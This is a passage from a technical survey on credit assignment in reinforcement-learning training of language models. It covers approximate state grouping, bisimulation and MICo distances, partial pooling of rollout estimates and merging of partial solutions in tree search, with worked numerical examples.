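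The value estimates for individual groups can still be badly wrong. If all partial solutions share one group at step 10, every bootstrapped value before step 10 equals the overall success rate. The first ten steps then get zero credit, no matter how carefully the overseer separated the earlier texts. With full rollouts, the group at step 10 would not affect the estimates before it.

### The standard theorem concerns planning

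The best-known bounds for approximate grouping answer a different question: how much an agent loses by planning with the groups and then acting in the full process. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, relax two of the exact conditions from the previous section. In one relaxed version, states may share a group if their optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. In the other, their rewards and their probabilities of moving to each group may differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the loss in value from any state is at most

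$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} \ \text{ (action values)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2\varepsilon\,\bigl(1+\gamma(|S|-1)\bigr)}{(1-\gamma)^3} \ \text{ (models)},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. They also cover two ways of grouping states by the relative sizes of their optimal action values, with constants that grow with the number of actions.

In the proof for action values, the optimal values computed for the groups are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones, by an argument like the one above. An agent comparing two actions may overrate one and underrate the other, so it can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ by choosing the wrong one. It can make this mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of the losses gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound for models is worse because many small differences in transition probabilities can add up. The sum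 in that proof runs over groups, so the number of groups could replace the number of states in the bound.

A policy can earn at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so a bound on the loss is uninformative if it exceeds this amount. At a discount of 0.99 the maximum is 100, and the bound for action values reaches it at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. In a reasoning problem with one final grade, a policy can earn at most 1, so the bound becomes uninformative at a much smaller $\varepsilon$.

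| Grouping at discount 0.99 | Tolerance at which the bound becomes empty, reward up to 1 per step | The same, single final reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar optimal action values | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Similar models, 1,000 states | 0.00000005 | 0.0000000005 |

These are worst-case limits, and a grouping can do much better in practice. Abel and colleagues use a discount of 0.95 in their examples, and at that discount the bound for action values rules nothing out once the tolerance reaches 0.025. But the groupings they draw use tolerances of 0.03 for a small taxi task and 0.5 for two simpler tasks. One of the simpler tasks is a grid of 40 cells in which moving up is always best. Even at a tolerance of zero, its states reduce to 10 groups, one for each row, with no loss.

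Even a tight version of the theorem would not help an overseer assign credit, because it bounds the loss from planning with the groups. The previous section implies that, under a final-answer grader, $\varepsilon = 0$ for a single group of all unfinished solutions to a problem that have enough length left. By the theorem, planning with this group loses nothing, but A and D would still get the same value.

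Hutter's 2014 work on aggregation removes another assumption in the theorem of Abel and colleagues, that the current state determines the probabilities of what comes next. According to Abel and colleagues, Hutter's bound for states with similar action values is the same as theirs, with a different proof, so his result applies more widely but is no tighter. It is useful when even the most detailed record available to the overseer omits something that affects the future, but it still concerns optimal values.

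### Measuring how nearly two states match

All these bounds take the spread as given, but an overseer who knew the spread would already know the values. Bisimulation metrics try to bound it from the behaviour of the states. Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no condition of the previous section by a distance,

$$D(s,s') = \max_a \Bigl( c_R\,|r(s,a)-r(s',a)| + c_T\, K_D\bigl(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',a)\bigr) \Bigr).$$

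The constants $c_R$ and $c_T$ set the relative weight of differences in immediate reward and later differences. The Kantorovich distance $K_D$ is the smallest total amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, where each unit moved from state $u$ to state $v$ is weighted by $D(u,v)$. Because $D$ is defined in terms of itself, the computation starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge. Two states end up at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

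If $c_T$ is at least the discount $\gamma$, the optimal values of two states differ by at most $D(s,s')/c_R$. If all states within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen centre are grouped, the groups' optimal values are off by at most $2\varepsilon/(c_R(1-\gamma))$. With the usual choice $c_R = 1-\gamma$, this bound is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, the same as in the planning theorem, so it also becomes vacuous at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

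A refined version of the bound replaces the radius with the average distance to the other members of the group. On a grid of 25 cells, Ferns and colleagues found this version much tighter than the simple formula, though both became looser as the discount factor rose. They also tried a cruder distance that was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but at high discount factors it went straight from merging no states to merging all of them.

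For free text with a final-answer grader, this metric, like exact bisimulation, assigns distance zero to unfinished solutions with the same length left. Its bound doesn't apply to the values of an imperfect policy. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) make the same objection in general in *MICo*, and give an example of a small process in which the values of two states under some policy differ by more than their bisimulation distance.

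The on-policy version averages rewards and transitions over the policy's choices instead of taking the maximum over actions. It does bound the policy's values, and Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, give the matching result for groups, again $2\varepsilon/(c_R(1-\gamma))$. They also bound how much the distances can change when the policy changes, so if each training update changes the policy only slightly, a grouping built on this metric goes out of date gradually.

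This distance separates C from D, although both have a value of 0.60. In one case from the previous section, the multiplication after C settles the outcome, while D still has a value of 0.60 after its next step. If both solutions take the same number of steps and there is no discounting, a state with value 0.60 is 0.4 away from certain success and 0.6 away from certain failure, so the distance between C and D is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. This reflects a real difference in how the two solutions develop, but it is a very loose bound on their difference in value, which is zero.

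### A distance that can be learned from samples

The Kantorovich distance requires the solution of an optimisation problem for every pair of states, and it needs the transition probabilities, which for text nobody has. MICo (short for "matching under independent couplings") avoids both problems by letting the two states evolve independently:

$$U(s,s') = |r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(s')| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(S_1, S_1')\bigr],$$

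where $S_1$ and $S_1'$ are next states that the policy reaches separately from $s$ and $s'$. A learner can update this distance from pairs of sampled steps, just as standard methods learn values, and in a finite process the estimates converge to the right answer if it keeps revisiting every pair. Castro and colleagues prove that $|V(s)-V(s')| \le U(s,s')$ for the policy in question.

The independence has a price, because a state with an uncertain future is at a positive distance from itself. This matters a great deal when the only reward is a final grade. Without discounting, and if all solutions have the same number of steps, every difference in reward before the end is zero, so $U$ is the probability that two independent rollouts get different grades. For values $p$ and $q$ this is

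$$U = p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

Castro and colleagues also define a reduced distance, which subtracts half of each state's distance to itself. In this setting, it simplifies to $(p-q)^2$. For the pencil problem, these formulas give the following distances.

| Pair | Values | Difference in value | MICo | Reduced MICo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and itself | 0.80, 0.80 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.332 | 0.0004 |
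| A and C | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| C and D | 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |

MICo's bound holds in every row, but its distances rank the pairs badly. C and D, which have equal values, are farther apart than A and C, whose values differ by 0.20. An overseer who merged the closest pairs first would merge A with C before C with D. If solutions differ in length, the distances grow further, because grades that arrive at different times can't offset each other.

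The reduced distance puts the pairs in the right order here but no longer bounds the difference in value. For these pairs, the difference is the square root of the distance, so a distance of 0.04 corresponds to a difference of 0.20. Castro and colleagues prove with a two-state example that the bound can fail, though they found that the reduced distance exceeded the difference in value on average in randomly generated processes. Those processes give a random reward for every action in every state, so they resemble video games more than proofs with one grade at the end. Their paper mainly used the distance to shape the internal representations of game-playing agents. This improved several agents across 60 Atari games, but it did not test whether merging states by this distance gives accurate values.

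### BIPACE's bound and the assumption behind it

BIPACE, the method for training agents that came up in the previous section, applies this theory to language models. In its best-performing version, a step's credit is the average outcome of the attempts in the group that took the same action, minus the average outcome of the whole group. The main bound concerns a simpler credit, the outcome of a single attempt minus the group's average. Wang and colleagues prove that if no two states in a group are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart in MICo distance, the bias of this credit is at most

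$$2L\varepsilon,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the value can change with the distance. The proof is the weighted-mean argument from the start of this section, with MICo supplying the limit on the spread. The factor $L$ is not needed for the true MICo distance, since the bound of Castro and colleagues already gives $L = 1$. And because the outcome is a real one and only the average comes from the group, one grouping error enters this simpler credit, not two. The best-performing version takes both averages from the group, and its bound needs the further assumption that the value of each action also changes at a limited rate with the distance.

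The premise is strict. In the table's undiscounted setting, a state with a value of 0.5 is at distance 0.5 from itself, so even two visits to that state could not form a group with a diameter of 0.2. Only states with values below about 0.11 or above about 0.89 could belong to such a group. The proposition is still true, but for uncertain states it guarantees little about the groups anyone would want to form.

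BIPACE also uses cosine distance instead of computing the MICo distance. It groups prompts whose hidden states (the lists of numbers inside the language model after it has read each prompt) point in similar directions. Wang and colleagues state that this is an empirical stand-in, and that the bound carries over only if cosine distance tracks the behavioural distance. Castro and colleagues trained their networks to make representations match MICo, but BIPACE adds no such training.

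The cosine threshold is hard to interpret as a limit on error, partly because the same value leads to very different amounts of merging in two related models. The default is 0.10 for a model with 7 billion parameters. In a calibration test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, 0.10 put everything into one group, while 0.05 gave 12 groups at the layer that Wang and colleagues chose. A threshold of 0.10 also does not guarantee that states in the same group are within 0.20 of each other, even in cosine distance. Two hidden states on opposite sides of a group's centre, each at distance 0.10 from it, are 0.38 apart, and the centre also moves as the group grows.

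Wang and colleagues cite the lower share of singleton groups as support for the bound. That share measures how much the method merges, not whether the merged states have similar values. Testing the assumption that they do would require running many separate rollouts from each member of some groups and comparing the results.

### Bounds without a discount

Discounting fits reasoning poorly because a correct answer is worth the same after 50 steps as after 5. Over 50 steps, a discount of 0.99 reduces the answer's value to 0.61 of the original, and the 0.95 that BIPACE uses in training reduces it to 0.08. An overseer who wants the probability of success needs a discount of exactly 1. At that discount, every bound with $1-\gamma$ in the denominator becomes infinite, and the equation that usually defines the distance can have many solutions.

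Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, solve the problem of definition by treating the distance as the value of a two-player game that starts from a pair of states. The challenger picks one of the two states and an action there. The matcher then picks an action in the other state and pairs up the possible next states. The challenger collects the difference in reward, and play continues from the new pair. The distance is the total the challenger collects when it plays optimally to maximise that total and the matcher plays optimally to minimise it. This total is always well defined, though it can be infinite.

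The error is infinite for some processes that never end. Zurek and colleagues prove that if a process settles into randomly revisiting states with different rewards, the MICo distance between every pair of states grows without limit as the discount approaches 1, because two independent copies of the process keep differing in reward forever. This doesn't happen when reasoning has a length limit, because every solution ends and earns nothing afterwards. If each solution gets a single grade of 0 or 1, the total difference can't exceed 2.

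Their distance bounds the difference in total reward between two states under optimal play. It also applies to a fixed policy, since fixing the policy leaves only one action in each state. The challenger then has no choices, and the matcher chooses only how to pair next states. For an overseer, this gives an undiscounted bound on differences in the probability of success.

The paper also bounds the error of bootstrapped values for groups. If the true values in each group differ by at most $e$, and the influence of the starting estimates halves every $K$ steps in the simplified process, the error is at most $6Ke$. For a fixed policy, $K$ is the number of steps within which at least half of the solutions finish, whichever group they start from. If $K$ is 10, the bound is $60e$. If solutions are limited to 50 steps and no group mixes texts from different steps, $K$ is at most 50 and the bound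 is at most $300e$, compared with $50e$ from the direct argument earlier in this section. The paper's bound is looser because it also covers groups that mix early and late texts, where a path through the groups can lead backwards and take longer to finish than any real solution.

The loss from planning can also be larger here. Acting on a plan made with the groups loses at most $19K$ times $e$ times the longest expected time to finish. If $K$ and that time are both 50, the bound is $47{,}500e$, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1 once the spread $e$ passes about 0.00002. By contrast, an overseer who pools full rollouts has an error of at most $e$, whatever the number of steps.

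### When a grouping is almost lumpable

Instead of comparing values, an overseer can ask whether the groups nearly form a Markov chain, meaning that the current group almost determines the probabilities of the next one. Theoretical work on credit assignment often assumes that they do so exactly. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, for example, argues that credit concerns abstract states and not the wording, since "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" have the same content. The analysis then assumes that the abstract states follow a Markov process, which is the lumpability condition from the previous section. (Emadi uses this to study how the influence of early steps on the outcome fades, the subject of a later section.)

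We can calculate directly how much error a small violation adds. Suppose solutions have $H$ steps, groups never mix texts from different steps, and finished texts in one group have the same grade. Suppose also that each group has one set of probabilities for the next group that differs from each member's true probabilities by at most $d$ in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. The true probabilities of any two members of a group then differ by at most $2d$.

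Now let two members write their next steps, with their random choices linked so that they land in the same group as often as possible. They part ways with probability at most $2d$. If they stay together, the same holds at the next step, and two solutions that stay together to the end get the same grade. After $t$ steps there are $H-t$ left, so the chance that they ever part, and with it the difference between their values, is at most

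$$2(H-t)\,d.$$

The same argument works if one of the two solutions follows the averaged probabilities of the groups, so this expression also bounds the error of a bootstrapped estimate. With 50 steps left and $d = 0.001$, the bound is 0.1, as large as the credit of most steps in the pencil example. With $d = 0.01$ it is 1, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Multiplying the chances that the two solutions stay together at each step, instead of adding the chances that they separate, gives tighter bounds of 0.095 and 0.64.

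The actual error can be far smaller than the bound, which assumes that solutions always end with different grades once they diverge. A solution that lands in a neighbouring group often has nearly the same chance of success. Deviations that raise the value at one step can also offset those that lower it at another.

Checking that a grouping satisfies the condition takes many samples. To estimate a single probability near one half with a standard error of 0.001, the overseer needs 250,000 sampled next steps from one text, and the condition applies to every text and every group. The same number of full rollouts from that text would estimate its value directly to within 0.001, without any grouping.

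## How coarse should the grouping be when samples are limited?

Pooling full rollouts keeps the bias of a value estimate within the spread of values in its group, but this bound doesn't include sampling noise, which grouping is meant to reduce. With 8 rollouts per text, the noise is often larger than the bias, so a grouping that looks too coarse can give the most accurate values even if it still assigns the wrong credit to individual steps.

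### When pooling beats separate estimates

Take a group of $k$ texts with true values $V_1, \dots, V_k$ and mean $\bar V$, and run $n$ rollouts from each. Two variances decide the matter:

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \frac{V_i(1-V_i)}{n}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_i (V_i - \bar V)^2.$$

$S$ is the average sampling variance of the separate estimates, and $T$ is the variance of the true values between texts. Separate estimates are right on average, so their mean squared error is just $S$. The pooled estimate averages $kn$ grades, which cuts the noise to $S/k$, but it misses each text's value by $V_i - \bar V$. Averaged over the group,

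$$E_{\text{separate}} = S, \qquad E_{\text{pooled}} = \Bigl(1-\frac1k\Bigr)T + \frac{S}{k}.$$

The second is smaller than the first exactly when $T < S$. The number of texts doesn't affect this condition, only how much pooling gains or loses.

Suppose there are 10 texts with values near 0.5 and 8 rollouts each. Then $S = 0.25/8 = 0.031$, and the root-mean-square error of a separate estimate is 0.177. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.05, pooling cuts this error to 0.073. If they have a standard deviation of 0.2, pooling raises it to 0.198. The break-even point is a standard deviation of 0.177, and it falls as the number of rollouts per text grows.

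| Rollouts per text | Break-even standard deviation, values near 0.5 | The same, values near 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.154 |
| 8 | 0.177 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| 800 | 0.018 | 0.008 |

So the best grouping depends on how many rollouts are available. In the pencil problem, the paraphrases A and B have values of 0.80 and 0.78, and pooling them is better until each has about 830 rollouts. A and C, with values of 0.80 and 0.60, are better kept separate once each has about 10. The next table gives the typical error of the four value estimates under four groupings.

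| Grouping | 2 rollouts per text | 8 rollouts | 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.319 | 0.159 | 0.045 |
| A with B; C and D separate | 0.284 | 0.142 | 0.041 |
| A with B; C with D | 0.225 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| All four together | 0.186 | 0.124 | 0.098 |

With 2 rollouts per text, grouping all four texts together is the most accurate. With 6 or more, splitting them into two pairs is more accurate, even though one pair combines a sound step (C) with an error (D).

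The rule minimises the average error, so it can leave a rare text with an inaccurate estimate. The previous section's group of nine paraphrases of A and one copy of D has a between-text standard deviation of only 0.063. Under the rule, pooling all ten is worthwhile up to about 42 rollouts per text, even though pooling gives the false step positive credit.

### Partial pooling

An overseer does not have to choose between a text's own estimate and the group's average. Partial pooling mixes them, with weight $w$ on the group:

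$$\hat V_i^{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,\hat V_i + w\,\hat V_{\text{group}}.$$

The mean squared error is a quadratic function of $w$. It equals $S$ at $w=0$ and the pooled error at $w=1$, so its lowest point is at least as good as either. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, prove that the lowest point is at

$$w^* = \frac{S}{S+T},$$

and that both extremes are strictly worse whenever $S$ and $T$ are positive. For the ten texts with 8 rollouts each, the best mixture has these typical errors.

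| Standard deviation of true values | Separate | Pooled | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.177 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.131 |
| 0.2 | 0.177 | 0.198 | 0.138 |

The gain over the better extreme is largest at break-even. It remains sizeable at 0.2, where full pooling does harm.

In a large group, the weight equals $\kappa/(\kappa+n)$ with $\kappa = \bar V(1-\bar V)/T - 1$, so the group's average counts for as much as $\kappa$ rollouts from the text itself. With a mean of 0.5, the average counts for as much as 99 rollouts if the standard deviation is 0.05, and about 5 if it is 0.2.

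Zeng and colleagues pool whole problems rather than partial solutions. GRPO-style training needs an estimate of the policy's success rate on each problem in a batch, and they mix each problem's own average with the batch average to get it. Measured against reference values from 128 rollouts per problem, the mixture's mean squared error was 39.4%, 25.1% and 13.4% lower than that of the problem's own average at 2, 4 and 8 rollouts. The benefit shrank as the number of rollouts grew, as the formula predicts. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, the mixture gave the best final accuracy at all three rollout counts, though by less than one percentage point each time. Among the other methods, batch averages did relatively well at 2 rollouts and per-problem averages did relatively well at 8.

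Two texts about different subjects can usefully share an estimate if their values are close. The formula has no term for subject matter, and one test mixed logic puzzles about liars with arithmetic puzzles on which the model had a similar success rate (13% and 15%). A weight of about 0.4 was still best, as it was for each kind of puzzle alone, although it reduced training noise by 5%, compared with 15% and 12% for the two kinds separately.

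*Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) derives a weight that behaves the same way, growing when rollouts are few or contexts are alike. HGPO and ProxMO, two agent-training methods covered in a later section, also use weights instead of hard group boundaries.

The guarantee assumes that $S$ and $T$ are known. The objection in the previous section was that an overseer who knew a group's spread would already know the values, but the *average* spread under a grouping rule is much easier to measure than any single value. Two rollouts from one text with value $V$ get different grades with probability $2V(1-V)$. If the rollouts come from two texts with values $p$ and $q$, the probability is $(p-q)^2$ higher than the average of $2p(1-p)$ and $2q(1-q)$. This excess averages $2T$ over all pairs of texts in a group, so $T$ can be estimated from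 how often grades differ. One group of ten texts with 8 rollouts each gives a very poor estimate, with a standard error of about 0.016 when the true value of $T$ is 0.0025. Averaging over 1,000 groups formed by the same rule reduces the standard error to 0.0005.

Sampling noise has to be subtracted from that estimate. Zeng and colleagues measure $T$ by the variance of the observed averages, which also includes $S$, so their weight on the group is too low. If all true values were equal, the best weight on the group would be 1, but their formula would give about one half.

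Partial pooling also can't show which of two texts in a group is better, because it moves both estimates towards the same average by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. It also doesn't fix the estimate for the copy of D among nine paraphrases. The best weight on that group is 0.84, which gives D an expected estimate of 0.75 and its false step a credit of +0.05.

### From value errors to credit errors

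The previous section showed that if each value can be off by up to $e$, a step's credit can be off by up to $2e$, so its sign is guaranteed to be right only when the true credit is larger than $2e$ in magnitude. The same limit applies to the summed credit of any stretch of a solution. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a training method for visual agents, derives this limit for a whole attempt and adds that it halves to $e$ when the starting value is exact. This helps with first steps, because every attempt at a problem starts from the same question and an overseer can measure its value well.

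If the question's value in the pencil problem is exactly 0.70, the sign of a first step's credit is safe when that credit exceeds the spread of the step's group. The table shows the credits that different groupings would give with unlimited rollouts.

| Grouping | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate (true credits) | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| A with B; C with D | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
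| A with C; B with D | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| All four together | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 |

Only the pairs A–B and C–D satisfy the condition, with spreads of 0.02 and 0. In the third row, A and C average exactly 0.70, so both steps lose their credit, and B's good step turns slightly negative. Yet this pairing would count as an improvement if judged by value error alone, because its typical error at 8 rollouts per text is 0.147, compared with 0.159 for separate estimates.

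When the texts before and after a step share a group, part of the step's lost credit can pass to the next step. Suppose a rule ignores opening calculations, so A and the bare question share an estimate of 0.75. The first step gets 0 instead of +0.10. If the next step leads to a value of 0.85, it gets +0.10 instead of +0.05. The extra 0.05 is half of the first step's lost credit. The other half is not passed on because the shared estimate is too high for the question.

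Noise can flip the sign of a step's credit even without grouping. With 8 rollouts, A's step gets negative credit 20% of the time and D's step gets positive credit 32% of the time. Merging D with C lowers D's error rate to 17%. Merging A with B doesn't help at this budget (A's error rate becomes about 23%), because averages of so few grades can take only a few values, and the nearest one above 0.70 is 0.75 with or without merging. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to get a guarantee that holds whatever the true value is. With probability $1-\eta$, an average of $m$ grades is within $\sqrt{\log(2/\eta)/(2m)}$ of the true value. At 95% confidence, 8 rollouts guarantee only ±0.48, and ±0.05 requires 738 rollouts.

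Squared error is a poor target when credits are this small. The overseer would learn nothing if all four first steps got zero credit, yet the typical error would be 0.095, less than any grouping achieves at 8 rollouts.

Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, studied such sign errors in a simulation. They gave eight partial solutions different true values, estimated each value from rollouts, and checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of the group's average. When the true values were close together, all eight signs were right less than half the time, even with 512 rollouts per partial solution. This is a strict test, because even signs that are each right 91% of the time would fail it more often than not. But on solutions sampled from a real model, credit from rollouts also needed about 512 rollouts per position to consistently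 beat GRPO's single credit per solution.

They also found that the difficulty depends on position in the solution. Early on, every partial solution has a value close to the model's overall success rate on the problem. Near the end, the outcome is almost settled and values are close to 0 or 1. By the pooling rule, an overseer should therefore group coarsely at the start, where $T$ is small and $S$ is large, and finely at the end, where $T$ is large and $S$ is small. This suits text fairly well, because late texts need pooling least and rarely have similar texts to pool with.

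*The Variance of Thought* (2026) gives a formula for the early steps in a simplified model. At each step, the policy makes the right choice with probability $p$, and a wrong choice is fatal. If $P$ is the value after a right choice, the credit of that choice equals one standard error at

$$n = \frac{1}{(1-p)^2}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

rollouts. With $p = 0.9$ and $P = 0.5$, this is 100. With twenty more such choices still to come, $P$ is 0.12 and the number rises to about 720. Real policies often recover from errors, as from D, so the model exaggerates how quickly $P$ falls with length.

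Some methods use the group to estimate the value before a step but take the attempt's own final grade as the value after it. A larger group doesn't remove the noise in that grade. *Back to the Definition* (2026) proves that, in deterministic environments, the error in the resulting credit stays above zero even with unlimited data if the policy sometimes takes actions after which both success and failure are possible.

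### Noise in step labels

Process reward models learn from labels that carry this sampling noise. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, prove that no unbiased estimate from the same rollouts has a lower variance than their plain average. Improving on that average requires other information, which they take from the next step of the solution. The value of a state is the average value of the states that follow it, so rollouts from the next state also give information about the current one. In their simulation, mixing in a small share of the next state's estimate made 8 rollouts about as precise as 10.

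This is partial pooling between neighbours in one solution, and it has the same weakness as partial pooling within a group. If the earlier estimate becomes $c\hat V_t + (1-c)\hat V_{t+1}$ and the later one stays the same, the estimated credit becomes $c(\hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t)$. The values improve, but each credit only shrinks and keeps its sign, even when that sign is wrong.

The effect on trained models was small and uneven. Sun and colleagues labelled 180,000 solutions with 8 rollouts per step, trained models on the labels, and used them to choose among candidate solutions to competition problems. With 32 candidates per problem, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.8% for one base model and stayed at 29.0% for another.

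Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, keep the noisy labels but account for the noise in training. Usual training treats 12 successes in 16 rollouts as an exact value of 0.75. Their model instead predicts a distribution over possible values, with a mean and a concentration, and is trained to make the observed count likely. The concentration corresponds to $\kappa$ above. It is low where texts that the network represents similarly produce widely different counts, so the network in effect forms its own groups, and the concentration measures how mixed they are.

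On mathematics problems with images, this raised the accuracy of picking the best of 16 solutions by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the base model. The selection rule also penalised steps with uncertain scores, so the gain does not come from better mean estimates alone. The ability to spot wrong steps hardly changed. It fell slightly for one base model, stayed level for another and rose by about a point or less for the other two.

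A cruder remedy is to coarsen the label itself. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes soft labels, which record the success rate, from hard labels, which count a step as correct if at least one rollout succeeds. With 8 rollouts, D gets the hard label "correct" 99.9% of the time. The label is very stable, but it puts the error in the same class as A. Its meaning also changes with the number of rollouts, since a text with a value of 0.05 counts as correct 34% of the time with 8 rollouts and 99% with 100. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the wrong labels mainly to the limitations of the model that completes the solutions, which neither pooling nor more rollouts would correct.

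Joining adjacent steps involves the same trade between bias and noise. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ForkGRPO*, cut a solution into segments and estimate a credit for each from $M$ rollouts at every boundary. For grades of 0 or 1, they prove that these credits have a lower mean squared error than any single credit for the whole solution once

$$M > \frac{1}{2H},$$

where $H$ is the average variance of the true credits within a solution. If the credits have a standard deviation of 0.10, the condition requires more than 50 rollouts per boundary. At 0.25 it requires more than 8, which is the number Jia and colleagues use. They make only four segments per solution, and longer segments tend to have larger credits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes the largest possible sampling variance at every boundary.

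They also shrink each estimated credit, reducing smaller ones by a larger proportion. With 8 rollouts and grades of 0 or 1, a credit of 0.125 shrinks to 0.025, while a credit of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.4. Small credits, which are the most likely to have the wrong sign, therefore have little influence on training.

### Letting the data choose

An overseer with several candidate groupings could use the data to choose between them. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for an agent that plans with groups from a fixed set of data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's loss is at most

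$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|G||A|}{\delta}}\,\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_T$ measure how far a group's members differ from the group average in rewards and transitions, $|G|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of groups and actions, and $n$ is the smallest number of samples for any group-action pair. The first two terms are the bias from grouping, which more data does not reduce. The square root is the noise, and coarser groups reduce it by raising $n$.

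The bias terms are unknown, so Jiang and colleagues use a statistical test to choose between two groupings, one of which subdivides the other. They compute action values with the coarse grouping, then update them once with the data sorted into the finer groups. If the largest change is at least twice the finer grouping's noise term, they select the finer grouping. Otherwise they keep the coarse one. They prove that this is as good as choosing the grouping with the lower loss bound, up to a factor of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, even if both groupings are imperfect. For a chain of successive subdivisions, the guarantee holds if the comparisons run from coarse to fine.

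The test is cautious. With a discount of 0.9, 100 fine groups, 5 actions and 95% confidence, each pair of group and action needs 2,200 samples before the threshold falls to a tenth of the largest possible total reward. The test also requires nested groupings, so its guarantee does not cover a choice between grouping by the numbers in a text and grouping by sentence similarity, which are not nested.

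The bigger obstacle for an overseer is that the test compares optimal values, which under a final-answer grader are equal for all unfinished solutions with enough length left. The test would therefore almost always keep the coarsest grouping, however much data there was. An overseer could instead compare the policy's own success rates, and split a group only when the rates of its two halves clearly differ.

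How clearly two subgroups should differ before an overseer separates them depends on the purpose. Splitting a group into equal halves lowers the value error as soon as the true difference between the halves' averages exceeds one standard error of that difference. The usual significance test requires about two standard errors, which takes four times as many rollouts. In the pencil problem, separating A and B from C and D lowers the error from 6 rollouts per text, but the expected difference reaches two standard errors only at about 23. An overseer who splits groups only when the difference is significant will therefore keep groups that are too coarse for accurate values.

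The overseer can use held-out rollouts to choose a grouping without setting a threshold. It estimates values under each candidate grouping, then checks how well they predict fresh grades. The expected squared prediction error is the unavoidable noise in the grades plus the squared error of the value, so the grouping with the lowest total has the most accurate values, whether or not the candidates are nested. The fresh rollouts come from the policy under study, which avoids the difficulty Jiang and colleagues point out in checking a new policy on old data over long horizons. The differences in prediction error are small, so distinguishing the two pairs from the single group of four at 8 rollouts per text would take several thousand fresh grades. That is practical for a rule that applies to many problems but not for a single group. For credit, the overseer would also have to check signs against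 fresh rollouts on both sides of a step, because judging by value errors alone would favor pairing A with C and B with D over no grouping.

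## What has merging partial solutions done in tree search and step labelling?

The pooling rule in the previous section favours merging when each text has few rollouts. This is usually the case in tree search, which spreads limited computation over many partial solutions. Researchers have merged states in tree search for more than a decade, first in games and planning and more recently in language-model reasoning, and this often saves more than half of the computation. It is much less clear whether merged states get accurate values. An overseer needs a sound estimate for every step, including the faulty ones, whereas a search succeeds if one good partial solution survives.

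### How paraphrases use up a search budget

A tree search keeps several partial solutions open at once. It picks a promising one, samples a few next steps, scores the resulting texts and repeats. Best-first search extends the text with the highest score, while beam search extends a fixed number of texts at each level. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives 16 to 128 rollouts as a typical budget for mathematics.

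Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) also records how often it has visited each branch and how well those visits ended. Its standard selection rule, UCT, picks the branch with the highest

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the branch's average result, $n$ is the number of visits to it, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried.

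Each paraphrase receives this bonus separately. Suppose that in the pencil problem, the search has visited the question 20 times, A eight times and its paraphrase B once. With $c = 1$, the bonus is 0.61 for A and 1.73 for B. The gap is larger than any possible difference between two success rates, so the search selects B over A, although the visits to A have already provided nearly all the information that B could.

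Measurements suggest that restatements make up much of a reasoning tree, though the share depends on the measure. Using a small language model, Lee and colleagues estimated it at about half, as the first section described. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, ran a wide beam search with Llama3.1-8B on grade-school problems and compared the embeddings of continuations of the same partial solution. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a trained network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Most pairs of continuations had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

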